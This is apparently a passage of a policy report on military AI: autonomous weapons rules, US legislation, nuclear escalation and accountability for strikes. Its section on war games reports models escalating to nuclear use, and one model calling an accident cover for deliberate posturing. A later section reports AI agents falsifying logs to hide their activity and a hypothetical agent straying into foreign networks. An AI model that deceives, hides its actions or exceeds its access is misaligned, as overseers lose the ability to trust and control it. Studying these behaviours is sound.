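A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be true today without contradicting the doctrine, which describes the future, but it is no assurance about the weapons the department will buy next.

There can also be a humanitarian case for approving the weapon. If an army can't use the drone against the truck, it may instead fire unguided rockets, which the directive doesn't cover, at the road. A drone that hits the wrong truck one time in fifty could kill fewer civilians than a barrage of rockets.

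### The objection that nobody knows what it will hit

Critics of autonomous weapons worry most about predictability. An operator who launches the searching drone knows what kind of vehicle it will attack but not which one. The commander may have judged one truck a fair target because the road was empty, but the drone might attack another parked outside a clinic, where the same explosion would do far more harm to civilians. If the facts change, no one can meet the duty to call off the attack, because the drone cannot receive orders.

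No one can call back an artillery shell either, as defenders can point out. But the gunner chose where the shell would land and could consider who was there, while the commander has to make that judgement for every place the searching drone might find a truck.

The seriousness of the objection therefore depends on where the drone is used as well as on its software. If the search area is one kilometre of desert road that a surveillance aircraft watched until a minute ago, the drone differs little from the shell. If the search area is a town, no operator could make the judgement properly. Approving the drone only for specified surroundings would be more useful than approving it without naming any.

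Human Rights Watch considers the whole directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. Its point about accountability is strongest when a weapon behaves as designed and still kills the wrong people, because the operator, the engineers and the three officials could each have followed the rules. Some campaigners would object even to a drone that never made a mistake, which is one reason they want a treaty.

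### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or issued a new text without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a revision appears, the 2023 text is the best guide to the rules, but people outside the Pentagon cannot be certain that it still applies in full.

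The memorandum contains conflicting indications of what a revision would change. It requires the national security agencies to make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct the drone while its link is down. Read strictly, the requirement would be tougher than any rule in the 2023 text.

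The Pentagon will probably read it differently. The memorandum also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and it criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritising cautious governance to prioritising speed of adoption. A revision could keep all seven checks and still weaken them, for instance by letting more junior officials sign off or by widening the exemptions.

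The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. An arms maker that wanted to prevent its drone from searching in towns would have to persuade the Pentagon to accept that limit openly, because it could lose the contract if it alone controlled the limit.

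### Ten days for a legal review

In late September Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the purchase and use of anti-drone weapons. The department's announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets a general limit of 10 days for legal reviews, starting when the lawyers have the necessary information. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If an official hasn't decided on a request within 30 days, the requester will notify the defense secretary's office.

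Much of this is sensible. Unknown drones have been flying over American bases, and two services reviewing the same jammer for the same use would mostly be wasting time. Ten days could well be enough for a net or a jammer.

But these reviews matter more for counter-drone weapons than for most others. A supervised turret that defends a base is exempt from senior approval, so the tests, the legal review and the safety review are nearly all the scrutiny it gets. Near a city, the lawyers and safety staff would need to know where its bullets come down and how well it distinguishes a drone from a small plane. If the tests haven't covered that, ten days won't be enough to find out. The lawyers could pause the deadline by saying that their information is incomplete, but they would be under pressure when they did.

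The pressure increased with a corrected copy of the memo dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's hub for counter-drone work. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. Recording the risk of delay is useful because a delay can get people killed, but so can a hasty approval, so officials should record the risk of acting in the same file.

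The correction also changed where legal reviews go. In the earlier version, a deputy general counsel responsible for unmanned systems was to receive completed reviews and help coordinate a fielding review. Completed reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and the correction removed the line about the fielding review. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain the changes. The new route puts a lawyer who works for the people trying to field these weapons between the reviewers and the general counsel, though the change may be only administrative.

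The department's announcement also says that the memo leaves the existing rules on operational use in place and does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November requires the team to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027.

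Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would probably include buying equipment. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the president can create a command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that the budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. According to the November memo, if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

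A single military command could make autonomous weapons safer by collecting reports of failures from every service, training operators to one standard and keeping a permanent team that plays the enemy. Each service now has to learn many of the same lessons on its own.

The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned weapons. Greenberg Traurig thinks the organisation planning the command is also likely to influence testing priorities. If one headquarters chooses the weapons, shapes the tests and trains the crews, the three senior officials may be the only people outside it who can reject a weapon. The 2023 directive lists who must submit weapons to them, including the military departments and Special Operations Command, but it predates the new command and doesn't mention it. A revised directive should add the command by name.

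### What Congress might write into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would make the senior review a legal requirement and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

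According to Liang, the draft would require that people be able to supervise the weapons and intervene in or end an attack, that fail-safes allow manual control, and that the systems record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would have to test the weapons under realistic conditions and keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, recommends a robotics command, and contains a separate prohibition concerning nuclear weapons.

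The text follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and borrows from another by Sen. Mark Kelly and Rep. Suhas Subramanyam. Sen. Elissa Slotkin also offered a proposal. Sen. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, is stricter than the committee's draft on several points.

| Issue | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft | HALO Act |
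|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an attack | People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must take appropriate care | Commanders and operators hold “ultimate human responsibility” | A designated commander, for each attack or class of attacks |
| Drone that loses its link | No specific rule | Fail-safes for manual control | It may not attack targets that no operator had selected |
| Records | Methods and data that staff can audit | Target-selection data and logic | The same, plus what the operators did |
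| Incidents | Data collection after fielding | A repository that includes near misses | A repository |
| Monitoring people in the US | Not covered | Less specific protections than in the rival bills | No tracking of a person's location without a court order, unless the law requires it |

The HALO Act would allow the drone that follows its original truck but forbid the one that searches for another. It would also change which semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. The directive considers what a weapon's designers intend, but the Act would exempt a weapon only if it has no capability to act autonomously, so an army could no longer avoid the review by promising to leave the search function off.

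It is unclear how the Senate committee's draft would affect either drone. Read literally, its requirement to allow supervision and manual control would rule out both, because nobody can supervise a drone after its link has failed. The committee almost certainly did not intend that, given its enthusiasm for autonomous weapons. It could resolve the question by copying or explicitly rejecting Schiff's short, clear clause on lost communications.

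The HALO Act keeps the directive's exemption from review for base-defence weapons, except where the weapon would fire over a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. In those places, officials would first have to certify that it can distinguish military targets from civilian ones. This requirement seems reasonable given that the weapon could skip review everywhere else, though it would delay the weapons that Hegseth most wants to speed up.

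The bill weakens responsibility by defining the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That could be a general a thousand miles away who learns of attacks the next morning but would still have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over them. Naming the officer who approved the particular mission would put the duty on someone able to carry it out.

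The HALO Act would bar the Pentagon from using AI to track people in the United States with data from brokers unless a court has approved it for that individual or the law requires it. This would forbid searching purchased location data for people who attend anti-war meetings. That search would no longer be lawful, so a lawful-use clause would forbid it too. The Act's rule is more precise than most of the companies' red lines, and it would bind every supplier's model.

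The House committee's version, which it approved in early June, is much shorter. It tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the content to the department. The argument for this is that weapons change faster than statutes, and a badly drafted rule, such as one on manual control, could ban a useful weapon for years. The argument against it is that the Pentagon was already ordered to update the directive by a deadline that passed in September.

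### The defence bill in December

By early December the House and Senate do not appear to have released an agreed text. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and the outgoing Republican majorities have little time left. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies the total defence budget as the hardest dispute, followed by how to respond to possible new military action against Iran. It does not list autonomous weapons among the main obstacles, so a compromise on them could pass quickly with the rest of the bill or fail with it.

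Government funding runs out on 11 December, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. Sen. Tim Kaine, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, told Defense Daily and other reporters that he expects the policy bill and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time".

If the two chambers fail to agree before the new Congress meets on 3 January, they will have to start again with a new bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. The provisions he helped write would then have a good chance of returning. A delay would also give him time to see whether Hegseth publishes a revised directive and to decide how much of the old one Congress needs to restore.

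## Preventing escalation and keeping nuclear decisions human

An attack can set off a larger war even if the weapon passed every review and the commander used it lawfully. Escalation is an increase in the scale or violence of a conflict, such as a move from threats to shooting or from conventional to nuclear weapons. AI could cause escalation by speeding up decisions on both sides, giving leaders false warnings, or recommending force too readily.

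### How AI could turn a crisis into a war

Suppose two rival warships collide, and each government would normally need six hours to plan a retaliatory strike. Their leaders have time to talk first. If AI cuts the planning to one hour, each government has to worry that the other will strike before the leaders talk, which is a reason to strike first. This pressure can arise even if both governments would have preferred a slower crisis.

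Faster software can also give leaders more time. If missiles would land in 25 minutes and analysts need 15 minutes to interpret the radar data, the president has 10 minutes left to decide. Software that did the analysis in two minutes would leave 23 minutes. Speed therefore helps most when a missile's flight time sets the deadline, and does the most harm when each side's deadline depends on how fast the other can act.

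False alarms are a bigger problem in nuclear warning than in target detection because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. An alarm would be right only about 9% of the time. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 99%.

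Satellite data no longer provide an independent check on radar data if one AI model interprets both. An enemy who learned to fool the model could fake both warnings at once. A terrorist group that wanted two countries to fight might try the same thing.

People sometimes recognize false alarms using knowledge that sensors don't provide. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches that had not happened. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles.

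Better information can also calm a crisis. A leader who has recent pictures of the other side's missiles still in their shelters has less reason to assume an attack is coming, and software can check far more pictures than analysts can. This is probably the best reason to use AI in early warning, provided that people can look at the pictures themselves.

AI advice can lead to war even if a person makes every decision. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of US European Command feeding a model data on Russian troop movements and asking for ways to deter an attack. Supporters hope a model would suggest options "without human bias or emotion". It might well produce one that tired staff had missed.

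Less emotion could also be a disadvantage. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, argues that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev responded to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A model may not feel such fear, even if it can describe a nuclear war in detail.

### War games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments on whether language models escalate conflicts. In each simulation, copies of a single model played eight invented nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

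All five models escalated at first, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in about 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7% of its actions. An army that asks a supplier for a model with fewer refusals should therefore check whether the new version is also more aggressive.

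*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national-security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of experts, in 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

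The models were more likely than the experts to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick out targets. More worryingly, the simulated experts hardly disagreed with each other, and describing them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. One reason to have a staff is that somebody may object to a bad plan, but members of these simulated staffs rarely objected.

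Payne's experiment at King's College London used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

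GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond nuclear posturing in games without a deadline, but it typically went as far as threatening an all-out nuclear strike in games with one. A tester who had tried only games without a deadline would have called it the safest of the three models.

The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that took the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a side with enough territory won, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. The samples are also small. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, but a player with an even chance in each game would lose all four one time in 16. The deadlines also came with different stories, so other details in those stories may have contributed.

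*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country on whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate, in a situation where launching guaranteed victory. Touchent gave each model three versions of the situation in four languages, 30 times each. Five of the models recommended launching most of the time in every language.

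Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less predictable. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. After Touchent added an instruction to reason only in English, the English figure rose to 93%. That instruction has no bearing on whether a nuclear strike is a good idea, and an officer could easily add a similar one for other reasons.

The largest of these tests does not reward models for winning. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, researchers at CSIS and Scale AI (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In half of the scenarios, the models had to say how far a real nuclear-armed state should escalate. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers to these scenarios, but threatening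 to use them in 8% to 22%.

The answers were also inconsistent. Each model got every question five times, and on the escalation questions it gave the same answer each time in only 43% of cases. For 24% of those questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and something milder on others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That difference may partly reflect the two countries' actual policies.

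Models used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, but the highest rate in the benchmark was 1.9%. Part of the gap exists because a crisis involves many decisions. A model that chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time would have about a 25% chance of choosing it at least once in 15 separate decisions. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game's rewards for escalation and from opponents who escalated in return.

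### What a simulated game can show

Simulated games are a good way to find faults in a model's advice. They have shown that a deadline or an irrelevant instruction can change that advice completely, and that a commander who asks a question once may get an answer the model would not repeat. Staff could therefore ask the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning.

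These tests can't show how likely AI advice is to start a war. A real commander can consult allies, ask for more intelligence or offer a conditional deal, while most of the tests limited the model to a short list of actions. When Jensen and colleagues let models answer "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control and each time proposed conditional cooperation. An armed force would also give the model its own documents and instructions, which could make its advice better or worse.

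Refusals also complicate the results. Touchent presented his scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. An officer who asked directly in a crisis might get a refusal instead of a recommendation to launch, unless the supplier had trained a military version to answer.

No commander received a model's advice in any of these experiments, and this is their biggest gap. Lamparth and colleagues had people and models play the same crisis separately. A more useful test would give half of the human teams a model's advice and compare how far the two groups escalated, with and without a deadline. It should include advice the researchers know is bad, because the result will depend on whether officers reject it or go along with it through automation bias. Until somebody runs that test, the fairest reading is that these models are too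 erratic for anyone to rely on a single recommendation, and that nobody knows how much harm one would do.

### Who decides on a launch

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short statement was not legally binding and had no means of verification. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some such commitment.

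A state might still be tempted to automate a launch, because a machine that retaliates by itself may deter an enemy that believes it could kill the country's leaders before they respond. Payne cites survey research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. But the machine would also respond to a false alarm, and nobody in Petrov's position could stop it. Missile submarines make retaliation credible without that risk, because an enemy can hardly destroy them all at once.

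*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that states could not realistically enforce an agreement because nobody knows how to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. That is a serious problem for a promise about how a model will behave. It matters less for a promise that only a person can order a launch, because each government can check its own procedures and has strong reasons to want them to work, although neither can inspect the other's.

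In the United States, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would turn the promise into law by prohibiting the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Liang reports. Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a wider bill on 2 June 2026 that would also keep AI out of nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that part. It approved its draft by 18 votes to 9, with Gillibrand voting against, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). The vote was on the whole defence bill, so it is weak evidence of how much support the nuclear clause has.

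Launching is only the last of several jobs that AI could do in a nuclear crisis.

| Job | What AI might do | Committee's draft | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Decide whether a radar signal is a missile | Allowed | Apparently allowed |
| Planning | Compare possible responses and predict the enemy's reaction | Allowed | Allowed, unless it counts as targeting |
| Targeting | Find enemy missiles and match weapons to them | Allowed | Banned |
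| Launch | Decide to fire | Banned | Banned |

### The information that reaches the president

Under the committee's ban, AI could still shape almost everything a president knows when deciding. Suppose warning software combines data from several sensors and reports an attack with high confidence. A second program predicts that the enemy will fire again within the hour, and a third ranks a nuclear strike first among four responses. The president has ten minutes to decide and chooses the first option. This complies with the ban because a human made the decision, but the president had little to go on except the software's output.

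The clause might cover this case only if read very strictly, because the president used AI "for" a decision to launch. That reading would also forbid a president from reading an intelligence summary that a model drafted, which the committee almost certainly did not intend.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow ban. It is easy to explain, and it matches what the United States already says it does, so the armed forces would not have to give up anything they use. It would also bind future presidents, who could otherwise drop the policy quietly. The obvious weakness is that, because the ban requires no change in current practice, it would do very little to make today's systems safer.

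Gillibrand's addition would matter more because targeting can be destabilising long before anyone decides to launch. Some countries protect their nuclear missiles by moving them around on trucks. If an enemy's AI became good at finding the trucks, such a country might fear losing its missiles and be tempted to fire them early in a crisis. A ban on AI in nuclear targeting would reduce that fear only if it covered the software that finds the trucks. Armed forces would resist such a ban because the same software can find trucks that carry ordinary rockets.

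Banning AI from early warning entirely would probably go too far. Software may detect a low-flying cruise missile that a tired operator would miss, and fewer false alarms would make everyone safer. A better rule would require at least one source of warning to reach the president without passing through any AI model. This would preserve the independent second check that, in the earlier example, raised the estimated probability that an attack was real from 9% to 99%. The rule should also forbid using the same model to judge whether an attack is happening and to recommend the response, since one mistake could then affect both.

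Exercises should also include planted false alarms, like the seeded errors for targeting officers. These measures would take money and perhaps a minute or two, which matters when missiles take 25 minutes to arrive. They are still worthwhile, because a president who launches in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

### The US–China channel

Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, are steps that rivals take to avoid misunderstandings without giving up weapons. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits, as well as a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. China's government confirmed both the next day, though it did not adopt Trump's term "super intelligence", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

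The announcement gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel. He also expected them to share ways of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

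The channel may not be mainly for military accidents. Bessent has suggested the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said a likely trigger would be an agent accessing computer systems without permission. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

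For example, an American cyber agent could leave a training exercise and enter a Chinese network that carries orders to missile units. If China found the agent during a tense week, it might suspect that the United States was preparing to disable its missiles. A quick call to explain the mistake could prevent a war.

The call can happen only if somebody in Washington knows about the mistake. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Armed forces would need a similar rule, since an officer might prefer not to report a runaway agent. The agents may also hide what they have done. VOA cites the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

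The other side also has to believe the explanation. Payne's games included accidents, in which the program replaced a model's action with a more forceful one and sometimes told only that model. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had pushed it there from a lesser nuclear option. In several games, Claude described its own accident in its written reasoning as useful cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. A human leader could think of that too, so saying "it was an accident" will do little by itself to convince the other side. The caller could make the claim more convincing by handing over the agent's logs, helping to remove the agent and standing down nearby forces.

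The channel would help most with false warnings and very little with bad advice. It would slow a crisis only if both leaders were willing to wait for the call, so they should agree beforehand to try it before retaliating for a suspected AI incident. They could also set a low threshold for notification at first and test the line every month. It would be worth making a few unnecessary calls to know that somebody will answer.

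A promise between two countries to keep AI agents out of each other's nuclear command and warning networks would go further. Each country could sometimes detect when the other had broken it, which isn't true of a promise about launch procedures. But a country can't easily tell whether an AI agent or a human hacker has broken into its network, so the promise would work much better if it covered every intrusion. Either country would find that hard to accept, because its spies would most want to be inside these networks if the other were preparing to attack.

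## Investigating failures and assigning responsibility

When an armed force bombs the wrong building, it needs to find out why before it repeats the mistake, and it owes the survivors an explanation. AI can make the cause harder to find, because the fault may lie in a version of a model that the supplier has since replaced, or in something an officer's screen showed for a few seconds.

Suppose an army bombs a warehouse that software flagged as a rocket depot. The warehouse held only flour, and the strike kills eleven people in the flats next door.

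### What investigators need

Investigators should first preserve the evidence. They need the exact version of the model and its settings, the images and reports that went into it, everything it produced, and a log of what each person opened, changed and approved. Running the model again is a poor substitute for the saved output, because a newer version may give a different answer and some models can give different answers to the same input even when nothing has changed.

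Investigators next have to reconstruct what each person knew, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on what was later found in the rubble. If there was a photograph of flour deliveries, for example, they need to find out whether the officer saw it or whether it was on a computer the officer couldn't use.

With this evidence, investigators can separate four kinds of error.

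| Error | What happened at the warehouse | Evidence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The latest photograph was from before the rockets left | Dates of the images used, and of any newer ones | Update the record and look for other old ones |
| Model | A recent photograph showed flour sacks, but the software labelled them rockets | Saved output, and tests on similar images | Retrain the model or restrict its use |
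| Interface | The software had low confidence, but the screen didn't show it | A replay of the officer's screen | Redesign the screen |
| Command | The officer had doubts, but a superior wanted approval within a minute | Orders, messages, workloads and interviews | Change the orders, and discipline people where they deserve it |

Several errors may have contributed to a failure, so investigators should repeat the decision, changing one thing at a time. If the model still reports rockets when given a newer photograph, old data can't be the whole explanation. If eight of ten similar officers approve the strike when shown the original screen under the same time pressure, punishing the officer who approved the real one will do little to prevent another failure.

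Good recordings can help investigators distinguish human error from equipment failure. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, US Navy investigators compared the combat system's data tapes with the crew's accounts. Crew members had reported the aircraft descending towards them, but the tapes showed it climbing. Without the tapes, the Navy might have blamed the radar for the crew's incorrect reports.

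To investigate a strike, an army needs records, most of which it can't create afterward. Before its first strike, it needs to be ready to archive every model version it uses, synchronize clocks across its systems, log when somebody last checked each target, and automatically record what reviewers see. It also needs to record who accepted the system's error rate. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy, since the unit has a reason not to preserve its own. The supplier's logs can't replace missing records if the supplier has no access to the classified network. The archive would be very valuable to an enemy, so the army would have to guard it as closely as its war plans.

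Compensation shouldn't wait until investigators agree on who was at fault. After an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person who died. The sum was small, but the payments didn't depend on a conviction. Central Command published a redacted report within seven months and disciplined 16 people.

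### Who can answer for a strike under present law

Four parties could be responsible for the deaths beside the warehouse, and a claimant or prosecutor would have to prove different things against each.

| Party | What someone must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | For a war crime, usually intent to attack civilians, or knowledge that the harm would be clearly excessive. For a military offence such as dereliction of duty, negligence can be enough | An honest mistake about the target is usually a defence to the war crime |
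| Commander | That the commander ordered an unlawful attack, or knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them | The second route requires a crime by a person, and software cannot commit one |
| State | That its forces made the attack, and that the attack broke an international duty such as precaution | Few courts can hear the claim |
| Supplier | That a defect, or a failure to warn, caused the harm | US law gives military contractors strong protection |

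Carelessness is the hardest case for criminal law. An officer who glances at the warehouse for ten seconds and sincerely believes it holds rockets has probably not committed a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Central Command used similar reasoning when it concluded that the Kunduz attack was not a war crime because the crew did not know they were firing at a hospital. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness as enough for guilt, which would cover an officer who knew the records were often wrong and approved the strike anyway.

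A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. If its forces could feasibly have checked the warehouse and didn't, the state has breached its duty of precaution. But states are generally immune from lawsuits in each other's courts over what their armed forces do in war, and US law bars most claims against the government that arise from combat.

US courts have also protected the makers of military software. Families of the airliner's passengers sued the United States and companies that helped build the Vincennes's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because the deaths resulted from combat. In a 1996 diplomatic settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

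A second protection for suppliers may fit AI less well. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about but the government didn't. The first condition may be hard to meet, because nobody writes precise specifications for how a frontier model weighs evidence. The last condition also gives suppliers a good reason to report faults, because a supplier that hid a known weakness would lose this defence, though it might still win under *Koohi*.

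### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the mistakes of some autonomous weapons. The searching drone from the earlier example can be used to test this claim. Suppose its testers honestly reported that it hits a wrong vehicle once in 1,000 attacks, and senior officials accepted that rate. A trained operator launches it over a desert road that the commander has properly checked. A minute later a minibus turns onto the road, and the drone mistakes it for a truck and kills nine people, even though everyone followed procedure.

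Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considers who that could be when an autonomous weapon kills. The programmers disclosed the risk, and the more a machine learns and chooses for itself, the less they control what it does. The commander didn't choose the minibus and couldn't have predicted the attack on it. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Since none of them can fairly be held responsible, he concludes that it would be wrong to use such a weapon.

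One reply is that the commander accepted the risk by launching the drone, much as a gunner accepts that some shells land wide. Sparrow had considered this reply and thought that holding the commander responsible would be unfair if the weapon really made its own choices, because the commander would be answering for the weapon's decisions.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke divides responsibility among the people who shape what the weapon can do, including developers, civilian leaders and officers. This suits the minibus case better. If the army makes 2,000 such attacks a year, the officials who accepted the error rate knew that about two would hit the wrong vehicle. They chose a policy that would kill someone, even though they didn't choose these nine people.

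Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare weapons with other engineered products, such as bridges, for which society tolerates a small failure rate. If the officials set a strict enough limit and the drone met it, the deaths could be a terrible accident for which nobody deserves blame. The comparison has a weakness because people who drive over a bridge benefit from it and can press their government to make it safer, while the passengers in the minibus may have had neither advantage.

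In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states pay for serious harm that autonomous weapons cause, even when nobody committed a crime. The families of the nine would then receive money and perhaps an explanation. But a rich army might treat the payments as a minor expense, so they would have to be large to make it more careful.

Sparrow's premise seems too strong for the drone in this example. It would also rule out artillery shells, which can stray because of a hidden fuse fault even when every inspector has done the job properly. A drone that mistakes a minibus for a truck is closer to a faulty shell than to a soldier who disobeys orders. His argument is much more persuasive for a weapon that keeps learning after its tests, because the officials would no longer know what risk they had accepted.

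The example also assumes that the procedures were good. If the army had accepted an error rate of one wrong vehicle in ten, everyone could still have followed the rules, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote them. The records should therefore name the people who accepted the error rate.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. Counts of the dead vary. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. A UN report used the local prosecutor's figure of 156, including 120 pupils, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175.

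The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it fired the missiles is strong. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible. In July, President Trump still said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

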